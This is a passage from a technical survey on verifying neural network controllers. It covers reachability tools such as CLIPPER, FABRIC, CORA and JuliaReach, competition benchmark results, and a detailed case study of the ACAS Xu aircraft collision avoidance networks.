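To make this possible, CLIPPER needs linear bounds for the plant's functions too. It starts from grid bounds like OvertPoly's and covers them with a single lower and a single upper plane. If L(p) is the lower bound at grid point p, the lower plane is a·x + b with

b = min over all grid points p of (L(p) − a·p).

This is the highest plane with slope a that stays below the grid bounds, so any slope gives a sound bound, and CLIPPER improves a by gradient steps. For x² on [−1, 1], the best upper line is the constant 1. After a split at zero, the best upper lines are −x on the left and x on the right, which reduces the area between bound and function from 4/3 to 1/3.

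CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any time step, which tightens the bounds on every plant function that depends on that variable. It can also split the input range of a neuron. It uses a gradient-based score to estimate which split would most improve the final bound. A first pass computes a box for each step, and a second pass over the connected graph tightens the boxes where the first could not settle the claim. After a split in the middle of the run, CLIPPER recomputes the later boxes for each piece.

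Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. Eight have specifications that hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. For the other four problems it computed reachable sets, which also counts as solving them in the comparison. CLIPPER therefore solved 10 problems, CORA 8, immrax 7, and CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERT's verifier 4 each. The table gives the times in seconds for seven of the eight valid specifications.

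| Problem | State variables, steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6, 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Attitude control | 6, 30 | 3.5 | no result | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Unicycle | 4, 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no result | 3,941 |
| Navigation, standard network | 4, 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | no result | unsupported |
| Navigation, robustly trained network | 4, 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | no result | unsupported |
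| Quadrotor | 12, 50 | no result | no result | no result | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4, 40 | no result | no result | no result | unsupported |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, in which the vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably because of the wrapping effect, since CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes. CORA produced the tightest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two.

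Splitting states in the middle of the run made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set into the same number of pieces. CLIPPER never split any neurons on these problems. Of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's network, only 7 could be either active or inactive in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant. Showing an advantage from splitting both states and neurons will therefore require tests on networks large enough to need neuron splitting.

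More seriously, all these results concern a simplified plant. The comparison replaces continuous motion with Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant during each step. If a plant follows dx/dt = x and starts at x = 1, 50 Euler steps of 0.1 s take it to about 117, while the real plant reaches about 148. The Euler model would therefore miss an unsafe set at 130. The pendulum benchmark shows that the simplification can change the result. Three tools proved the sampled, continuous version in the 2026 competition, but simulation finds a violation in the Euler version. A proof for the real plant would need to bound the Euler error and the motion between steps.

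### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set or the goal and finds the earlier states that lead there. With disturbances, a state may lead there under some disturbances or under all of them. Adding a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 to the small example gives x′ = 0.4x + w. If the target is [−0.2, 0.2], the states that reach it in one step under at least one disturbance are [−0.75, 0.75], and the states that reach it under every disturbance are [−0.25, 0.25]. Akinwande and colleagues call these the may-reachable and must-reachable sets.

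Proving that a system avoids an unsafe set requires an over-approximation of the states that may reach that set within a given number of steps. If this over-approximation contains no initial state, the system is safe for that many steps. To prove that the system reaches a goal, we need an under-approximation of the states that must reach it, because an over-approximation could include states that miss the goal.

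Backward analysis is harder because many states can produce the same command, so a network generally has no inverse. A tool therefore has to start with the whole operating domain, where its bounds on the network are loose. Hamilton-Jacobi methods, the classical approach, compute a value for every point on a grid, which takes too much computation as the number of state variables grows.

Akinwande and colleagues encode one or more steps as a mixed-integer program and compute a box around the states that may reach the target. They then repeat the computation with that box as the domain, which gives tighter bounds and a smaller box, and stop when the box no longer shrinks much. On an attitude control problem, this produced sets over 2,900 times smaller in volume than those from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, and took less time. For the under-approximation, their most successful method samples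 states, fits a box among those that reach the target, and accepts the box only if a forward analysis confirms that every state in it reaches the target.

FABRIC, introduced in March 2026, combines forward and backward analysis. For an avoid claim, it computes most of the steps forwards from the initial set and the last few backwards from the unsafe set. The claim holds if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last forward set also avoids all the backward sets. A reach claim holds if the last forward set lies inside the set of states that are guaranteed to reach the goal.

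FABRIC's speed-up over forward analysis alone depends on the problem. On a 50-step unicycle problem, where FABRIC ran 3 of the steps backwards, forward analysis alone took 2,928 s for the largest network. FABRIC took 385 s for the reach claim and 409 s for the avoid claim. One forward run settles both claims, so it should be compared with FABRIC's total of 794 s. On that basis, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster for the largest network and about 2.2 times faster for the two smaller ones. On TORA, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, forward analysis took only 2 to 3 s and FABRIC was slower. On attitude control, FABRIC proved the avoid claim about 1.7 times faster than forward analysis but took up to twice as long for both claims together. These tests used OvertPoly's forward method, and CLIPPER has since solved the competition's unicycle problem about 50 times faster than OvertPoly, so FABRIC's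 speed-up might be smaller with a newer forward method.

### Choosing a method

No method is best for all systems. The following guide assumes that simulation has already failed to find a violation.

| Plant, network and horizon | Try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant in discrete time, small ReLU network, few steps | Star sets, hybrid zonotopes or mixed-integer programs, which can be exact | The number of cases can double with each undecided neuron |
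| Linear plant with many state variables | Linear bounds that keep the command tied to the state; Everett and colleagues handled 270 variables | Large initial sets need splitting |
| Smooth nonlinear plant in continuous time, small initial set | Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes | Cost rises with the number of state variables and the polynomial degree |
| Vehicle that turns | CORA's polynomial zonotopes | Large plants and networks |
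| Larger network with any common activation function | CROWN-Reach for continuous time, CLIPPER for discrete time | Errors where two representations meet (CROWN-Reach); boxes and Euler steps (CLIPPER) |
| Quick first attempt on a nonlinear plant | immrax | Boxes grow quickly when coordinates are strongly correlated |
| Many steps and a clearly defined goal or unsafe set, with slow forward analysis | A few backward steps, as in FABRIC | Backward steps are expensive and can cost more than they save |

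Growth of the computed sets over the first few steps is a useful warning for long horizons. In the small example, the zonotope bound shrinks by 20% per step and would work for any horizon, while the interval bound doubles at each step and is useless almost immediately. If the sets keep growing while simulated runs settle down, a tighter representation or an early split will probably help more than extra computing time. If the plant and controller do not change with time, the analysis can stop once a computed set fits inside an earlier one, because every later state must lie in the sets already computed.

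## How large a system the tools can handle

The fullest public record of what these tools can do is the yearly competition at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Many of the benchmarks so far come from this competition, which has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. The organisers don't rank the tools. According to Sasaki and colleagues, they aim to show how existing methods perform on common problems, which scientific venues rarely publish because they focus on new techniques. Participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join, and the organisers acknowledge that the choice may suit some tools better than others.

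Since 2023 all the tools have run on shared hardware, which in 2026 was a server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. This makes computing times easier to compare, although each tool's programming language still affects them. Developers tune their tool's settings for each benchmark, and the computing times don't include that work.

*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with three tools and ten benchmarks. The organisers later added a navigation task and CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and have used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024. Five tools took part in 2025 and four in 2026 (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach).

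The competition's benchmarks use small controller networks, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. These limits come from the benchmarks, so some tools might handle larger networks. But even at this size, none of the four tools reached a verdict on spacecraft docking or the full version of CartPole. At least one tool reached a verdict on each of the other problems.

### What makes a problem hard

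The table gives some of the 2026 results, with times in seconds for the instances that a tool verified.

| Benchmark | State variables | Runs of the network | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,466 | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 (smaller initial set) | unknown | no result |
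| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The unicycle, CartPole (listed as "Balancing" in CROWN-Reach's results) and docking problems all have four, but the unicycle problem takes about ten seconds, while the docking problem has been open since at least 2023.

The quadrotor is a drone that must climb to an altitude of about 1 and stay there. Its three starting coordinates and three starting velocities each range from −0.4 to 0.4. CORA verified this in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach verified it only after its developers cut all six ranges by a factor of 100, to between −0.004 and 0.004, so its proof covers a trillionth of the original volume. Simulations suggest that the controller works across the full original ranges, so the obstacle is JuliaReach's precision.

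### Error that returns at every step

The error that a tool adds in one control period carries over into the next, but a well-designed controller counteracts it by bringing nearby trajectories closer together. Whether a proof succeeds depends largely on which effect is stronger. How much error is acceptable depends on the claim being proved.

CartPole leaves little room for over-approximation error. The cart's position and the pole's angle both start within ±0.1 and must stay within ±0.001 from 8 s onwards. The controller runs every 0.02 s, so the computed set has to become a hundred times narrower in 400 control periods, or about 1.1% narrower per period if the reduction is spread evenly. If over-approximation widens the set by 1.1% per period, it cancels this reduction and the proof fails, even if every real run reaches the target. The quadrotor's altitude range has to shrink from ±0.4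 to ±0.06 in 50 periods, or about 3.7% per period, so the error at each step can be roughly three times as large.

CORA verified CartPole after its developers reduced every range in the initial set to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the tools' bounds looser. Some errors occur at every control step regardless of its length, for instance when a tool simplifies its representation of the reachable set, and they occur ten times as often with steps of 0.02 s as with steps of 0.2 s. Shorter steps should partly offset this, because each command has less effect on the plant.

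Long horizons cause trouble in the same way because errors compound. If overapproximation widens the computed set by 1% per period, the set is about 1.6 times its correct width after 50 periods and about 145 times after 500.

In the docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another, and for 40 s its speed must stay below 0.2 + 2n × distance, where n is 0.001027. The equations of motion are linear, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the problem's difficulty to the speed limit, the competition's only nonlinear specification. The initial set adds to the difficulty because it leaves almost no margin. In its worst corner, both velocity components are 0.28, so the speed is about 0.396. The distance there is about 99, so the limit is about 0.403. A tool that overestimates the speed by 2% near that corner can't prove that the spacecraft stays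 below the limit.

JuliaReach verified docking in 7 s when its developers halved the range of each velocity component, which lowers the highest starting speed to about 0.198, less than half the limit. Accumulated error would probably have prevented a proof of the full problem even with a larger margin, because CORA's reachable set grew rapidly over the 40 s while its simulated runs stayed stable.

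### The price of splitting

Splitting the initial set soon requires a lot of computation, because dividing each of n ranges into k parts gives kⁿ pieces to analyse. Covering the whole quadrotor set with pieces as small as the one JuliaReach verified would require 100⁶ (one trillion) of them. Analysing them one after another, at about 10 s each, would take some 300,000 years.

CROWN-Reach limited the number of pieces to 1,024 by dividing three of the six ranges into eight parts and one into two, and leaving the other two whole. The pieces took 3.4 s each on average, with many running in parallel. Dividing all six ranges into eight parts would have produced 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the same rate.

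A more precise analysis needs to split the initial set into fewer pieces. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), NNV, the tool based on star sets, split the single pendulum's initial set into 1,400 pieces and took 99 s, while JuliaReach used 12 pieces and took 11 s. On TORA, the cart stabilised by a rotating weight, NNV needed 768 pieces for one of the three controllers, while JuliaReach verified the same controller in less than half a second without splitting.

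JuliaReach had more difficulty with TORA's ReLU controller, using 240 pieces and 66 s in 2026. CROWN-Reach verified that controller in 3 s with 12 pieces. The ReLU controller also has a larger initial set and a longer horizon than the other two, so the activation function may only partly explain JuliaReach's difficulty.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, tests whether training can make verification easier. Its two controllers each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights using individual states. The other comes from set-based training, which represents the uncertainty around a state as a set and adjusts the weights using the whole set. Giving very different commands in nearby states would widen the reachable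 set, and set-based training can discourage a network from doing this.

| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

The change in training made verification with CORA about 180 times faster. Most improvements to the tools have produced smaller gains, so designers who want a proof should plan for verification before they train the controller. The evidence comes from only one pair of networks on one task, and the benchmark doesn't compare how efficiently the two robots drive.

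Training image classifiers for robustness can reduce their accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel. One network design classified 84% of test images correctly when trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, but 57% when trained for changes of up to 8/255. A controller trained to tolerate large uncertainties might similarly lose performance.

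Robustness does not guarantee safety either. The double pendulum benchmark has two controllers, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". Tools verified the less robust one but found that the more robust one violated its stricter requirement.

### Verdicts that depend on the model

The result for the single pendulum, which passes with sampled control and fails with continuous feedback, can also change with a small change in the initial set. In 2023 the starting angle could be as large as 1.2 radians, and both CORA and JuliaReach found violations. The limit is now 1.175 radians, about 1.4 degrees less, and the tools that model sample-and-hold verify the property.

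The requirement for the less robust double pendulum controller has changed too. In 2023 all angles and angular speeds had to stay between −1.0 and 1.7, and CORA and JuliaReach found violations. The range is now −1.7 to 2, and two tools have proved that the angles and speeds stay within it. Some of the increase in verified benchmarks since 2023 therefore comes from easier requirements rather than better tools.

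The attitude control results are harder to interpret. In this benchmark, a rotating body must avoid a set of unsafe orientations and rotation rates for 3 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does with sampled control, in 3 to 7 s. The results tables in the 2025 and 2026 reports list a violation for immrax, but according to the text of both reports, immrax's developers verified the benchmark. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write in their discussion that immrax found a counterexample, but neither report shows a violating run, though both show one for the pendulum. It is therefore unclear whether continuous feedback changes the result on this benchmark.

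### Progress from 2025 to 2026

The lists of verified, falsified and unknown instances hardly changed for the four tools that returned in 2026. NNV did not return, but other tools had already settled every instance that it settled in 2025. Progress was also slow in 2025, when CORA verified one more instance and the other returning tools added none.

The clearest change in 2026 was in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers rewrote its Taylor model code. Its time fell from 232 s to 66 s on TORA's ReLU controller, from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum, and from 16 s to 7 s on the unicycle. But it became somewhat slower on attitude control and the navigation controller trained on sets. CORA's time on the quadrotor fell from 358 s in 2023 to 30 s in 2025, then rose slightly to 33 s.

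These results may understate progress in the field. The competition covers only the tools that enter, and CLIPPER, for example, did not enter. The benchmarks also haven't changed, so they can't show gains on larger systems. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks, more complex plants and more demanding specifications.

### How far verifiers get without a plant

Verifiers that analyse a network on its own can handle much larger networks than closed-loop tools can. In 2026, 13 tools entered VNN-COMP, the competition for this open-loop verification. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%).

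Three tools solved all 186 instances on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, within a limit of about two minutes per instance. The original verification attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the docking controller, which has about 68,000. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties.

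CROWN-Reach comes from the same research group as α,β-CROWN and uses the same kind of bounds, yet it took nearly an hour to verify a quadrotor controller with 192 neurons. This is partly because each VGG-16 property concerns one pass through the network, for small changes to a single image, while CROWN-Reach has to bound the quadrotor's network 50 times for each piece of the initial set, each time over the set produced by the previous step. It also has to bound the plant's motion. CROWN-Reach can analyse the network on GPUs, but it computes the plant's Taylor models on CPUs.

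Handling large systems is also of little use if a tool gives wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers award 10 points for each correct result and subtract 150 for each incorrect one.

The networks are small again in the VNN-COMP benchmarks that include a plant. The cersyve benchmark combines the plant, the controller and a safety certificate in one network, and tools must determine whether the certificate holds throughout a bounded state space. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the stability of a simplified quadrotor, with a small neural network in place of the equations of motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances, but the next best tool solved only nine. Both benchmarks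 cover a single step of the loop from every state in a region, so error does not build up over hundreds of steps.

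## A worked case: collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Researchers have analysed ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, both one decision at a time and in the closed loop. They have proved some versions safe and found near mid-air collisions in others.

### From a decision table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu gives its own aircraft, called the ownship, one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The choice depends on seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

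The designers worked out these choices in advance by dynamic programming. They divided all encounters into a grid of states and computed a score for each advisory in each state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule, which starts from scores of zero and runs until they settle:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

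Here R is the immediate reward for advisory a in state s, and T is the probability that the next state is s′. The maximum is over the next advisory a′, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

The rewards penalise near collisions heavily and alerts lightly, so the table allows some risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert. If flying on carries a 0.5% risk of a near collision and a turn would remove that risk, flying on scores −0.005 and turning scores −0.01, so the table gives "clear of conflict". A safety proof, by contrast, must rule out even improbable near collisions.

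*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ACAS Xu lookup table takes up over 2 GB, which is too much for older avionics. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB.

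Neural networks reduce this to about 3 MB. The prototype uses 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and outputs a score for each of the five advisories.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables they compress. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it gives a turn, which is where accuracy matters most. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong turn instead of a weak one. Others may come from different versions of the table, since Julian and Kochenderfer write that the prototype networks were trained on an early version.

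### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex algorithm for linear constraints to ReLU networks. To check a property, Reluplex searches a region of inputs for one that produces a forbidden output. If none exists, the property holds. The team wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu, each describing a sensible response to some situation. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues checked these properties on only some of the 45 networks, according to Boniol and colleagues.

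The properties became a standard test for network verifiers, but Julian and Kochenderfer call them sanity checks. Proving them does not establish whether the aircraft will avoid a collision, as the earlier example of alternating turns showed.

### Closed-loop guarantees for two simplified systems

Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. HorizontalCAS issues the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu, but the ownship always flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. VerticalCAS issues nine advisories about climbing and descending, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

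They divided the state space into cells and used ReluVal, another network verifier, to find every advisory that a network could issue in each cell. They assumed that any of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, the system is safe at all later times too.

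| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 125 neurons each | 9, with 125 neurons each |
| Size of table and of networks | 40.6 MB and 442 KB | 1.22 GB and 103 KB |
| Agreement with the table | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| Cells | 74.1 million | 653,600 |
| Time to bound the networks | 227 CPU-hours | 5.5 CPU-hours |
| Separation proved | 1,046 ft horizontally | 390 ft vertically when horizontal separation is lost |

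Both proofs depend on how closely the aircraft follow the model. In the VerticalCAS model, the intruder flies level and the pilot responds to climb and descent advisories with a vertical acceleration of about 12 or 13 ft/s². The proof still holds if the acceleration is off by up to 5 ft/s², but with an error of 6 ft/s² the guaranteed separation falls to 12 ft.

The proof also fails if the pilot can take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the intruder is just above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, the system switches its advisory to "climb", and the pilot's late response can bring the aircraft together again. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee with a rule that blocks a second reversal. Researchers have also analysed VerticalCAS over unlimited time with a different method,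 differential dynamic logic.

HorizontalCAS tolerates less error. Its proof requires exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, and fails if either aircraft deviates even slightly. New networks, trained on a table with a lower penalty for alerts, tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but issued alerts more often. The method could not prove safety with position errors of 5%, or for two aircraft of equal speed. An intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it into a near collision, whatever the network does.

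Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu for checking the aircraft only at separate instants. Julian and Kochenderfer's method also checks at separate instants, one second apart, but for HorizontalCAS the margin is large enough to cover the gaps. The two aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 ft/s, and no moment is more than half a second from a check. The distance between them can therefore fall at most about 193 ft below the proved minimum of 1,046 ft, so it stays above 850 ft.

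### Searching backwards from every near collision

Bak and Tran attempted a much broader proof, covering the 45 prototype networks at ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. They still assumed perfect sensors, exact turns and an intruder that flies straight, but they changed the controller by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. One run of the network then gives the command for every state in a grid cell. This state quantisation works for a network of any size or type because it does not require bounding the network's output over a region.

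The analysis runs backwards from near collisions:

1. Divide all near collisions into small sets. Only the relative geometry matters, so the intruder can be at the origin, flying east. The first grid used steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. This gave 4 squares for the ownship's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the heading. With five possible last advisories, and either level flight or a changing altitude difference, the total is 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 sets.
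2. For each set, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this step is exact.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that overlaps the earlier positions. Keep the cells in which the output matches the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat from those cells. If none remain, the near collision is unreachable. If the distance exceeds 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a route from a permitted starting state to a near collision.

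Rounding avoids the usual obstacle to backward analysis, the network's lack of an inverse, by leaving a finite list of cells to try.

A route found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran run the original, unrounded controller from the same starting state. If that run is safe, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof that a rounded system is safe or a real counterexample.

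The search usually took less than a minute to find near collisions that the original controller reproduced. The paper gives four counterexamples in full, two from this search and two from later ones with restricted speeds:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but 56 s later they were 309 ft apart |
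| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship was already moving clear, but turned back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The ownship kept turning right and was 498.5 ft away when the aircraft reached the same altitude |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision |

In the second case, the system created the danger. The intruder approached from behind. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,250 ft apart, as calculated from the trace's starting state. Instead, the networks advised right turns for most of the next minute, and the aircraft came within 254 ft of each other. Bak and Tran point out that the usual evaluation can hide such cases because it compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system that prevents many near collisions and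 causes a few scores well on that measure.

A jump in the bearing input probably caused the last case. Bearings run from −180 to 180 degrees, so the input jumps from one end of the range to the other when an intruder crosses directly behind the ownship. The advisory switched at exactly that moment.

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million sets, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The third counterexample shows that the guarantee does not extend far below 1,000 ft/s.

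This proof does not cover the original networks, since rounding can change their advisories. It also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 ft/s, move 2,400 ft relative to each other between checks, so they could cross the whole 1,000 ft width of the collision zone unnoticed. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time.

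Random simulations were also run for comparison, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each type of encounter. In level flight, a batch had 17 near collisions on average, or about 1 in 88,000 runs. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about 1 in 21 million runs, because a run also had to start with the right amount of time left. The starting states were spread evenly over the operating range, so these are not operational rates.

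Random runs also missed some types of failure. In the level-flight near collisions they produced, the intruder averaged 998 ft/s and the ownship 133 ft/s. The ownship never flew faster than 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a near collision with the ownship flying at 882 ft/s. The slowest intruder flew at 928 ft/s in the random failures and 390 ft/s in those found by the backward search.

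The positive and negative results do not conflict, because they concern different speeds and different controllers. HorizontalCAS has its own networks and a single pair of speeds, with the ownship slightly faster. At those speeds, Bak and Tran's method also proved the rounded ACAS Xu prototype safe in level and non-level encounters. That proof took 61 s on the same server, or at most about 2 CPU-hours. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS took 227 CPU-hours, but it covers the networks without rounding. The failures occur at other speeds in the operating range, often where the intruder is several times faster and the ownship can do little to avoid it.

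### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

The VerticalCAS benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues starts with the ownship descending, 129 to 133 ft above an intruder in level flight, 25 s before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The vertical gap must stay above 100 ft at each of the next ten seconds. The competition report gives the climb and descent advisories in feet per second, but they should be in feet per minute, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's original, because 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound. The report's unit for the starting descent rates, feet per second, is correct.

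| Initial descent rate | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst acceleration | Gap after the hardest permitted pull-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s (1,170 ft/min) | Verified | Verified | 111.5 ft |
| 22.5 ft/s (1,350 ft/min) | Verified | Violation | 105.5 ft |
| 25.5 ft/s (1,530 ft/min) | Violation | Violation | 99.5 ft |
| 28.5 ft/s (1,710 ft/min) | Violation | Violation | 91.8 ft |

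CORA and CROWN-Reach gave all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach produced the same verdicts for the four cases with the middle acceleration. None of these results covered a pilot who changes the choice of acceleration from one second to the next, which the full benchmark allows.

The last column gives the smallest gap at any whole second, calculated by hand for an aircraft that starts 129 ft above the intruder and accelerates upward at a third of gravity, the most that any advisory allows. Even with that acceleration, the gap falls below 100 ft at the two fastest descent rates, so no network could meet the requirement. At 22.5 ft/s, whether the gap stays above 100 ft depends on how strongly the pilot responds to an ordinary climb advisory. The gentlest response, a quarter of gravity, leaves 97.7 ft, and the middle response leaves 102.8 ft.

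When a violation occurs here, the aircraft still have at least 15 s before they lose horizontal separation, so it is not a near mid-air collision. These violations do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee, which concerns the vertical gap once horizontal separation is lost.

### Keeping the table's exact decisions

Two groups have tried to remove the compression errors rather than prove them harmless. A safety net stores the correct advisory for every state in which the network gives the wrong one. At run time, the controller checks this store first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

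In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues published open-source versions from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They ran the networks on every grid point of the two simplified systems. For HorizontalCAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of points on average, and the networks and stored corrections together take 4.76 MiB. For VerticalCAS, they were right at 97.77%, but the corrections bring the total to 222.83 MiB.

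Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, which makes the saving look larger than it is. The HorizontalCAS table takes 40.6 MB and the VerticalCAS table takes 1.22 GB. Both tables store a score for every advisory, whereas the safety nets return only the best one. A plain list of best advisories, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36 MB for VerticalCAS. Both lists would be smaller than the safety nets as built. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter file format would shrink the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB.

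The controller is guaranteed to match the table exactly at every grid point. Between points, it rounds the state to the nearest one, while the original tables interpolate between scores. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu used formal verification to check agreement over continuous boxes, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude. Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets several of the European regulator's objectives for learned systems, and other researchers have built a structured safety argument for the earlier safety net.

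In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues used a binary decision diagram instead of a network. They numbered the grid values of each input and wrote each state as 30 bits. The diagram tests these bits one after another until it reaches an advisory, and it stores identical branches only once. For example, if every state with a certain first bit leads to "clear of conflict", a single branch replaces millions of entries. Testing the bits in a better order reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

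The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each original table. Even a plain list of best advisories would need about 90 MB per table, at least 30 times as much as a diagram. On a desktop computer, the diagrams averaged 0.45 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

The diagrams reproduce every entry's advisory exactly, but they discard the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders, so the diagrams work only for encounters with a single intruder.

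An exact copy can also be used to check the tables themselves. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties on all five diagrams. Four failed on at least one diagram, and the original tables had the same violations. A network that satisfies one of these four properties may therefore depart from the table it was meant to copy, and engineers have to decide whether the table or the property is right.

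Neither method proves that aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran searched for failures of the networks, and their results do not show which of the near collisions would also have happened with the tables. An exact copy would remove the failures that compression caused and keep any that were already in the table. Closed-loop analysis would still be necessary, but it might be easier. Safety nets and decision diagrams already round the state to a grid, so a backward search adapted to that grid could apply to the controller used in flight.

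## Proving safety for unlimited time with differential dynamic logic

The competition's cruise control proofs cover only 5 s of driving. With a control period of 0.1 s, the network runs 36,000 times in an hour's drive, compared with 500 times in the competition's longest benchmark.

A safety proof can cover unlimited time by using an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. The proof then has to cover only one control period, starting from every state in the set. Reachability tools sometimes find an invariant as a by-product, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs, where the set of reachable cells stopped changing. Differential dynamic logic instead lets engineers start from an invariant they already know, such as the condition that a car can always stop in time.

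### Hybrid automata and hybrid programs

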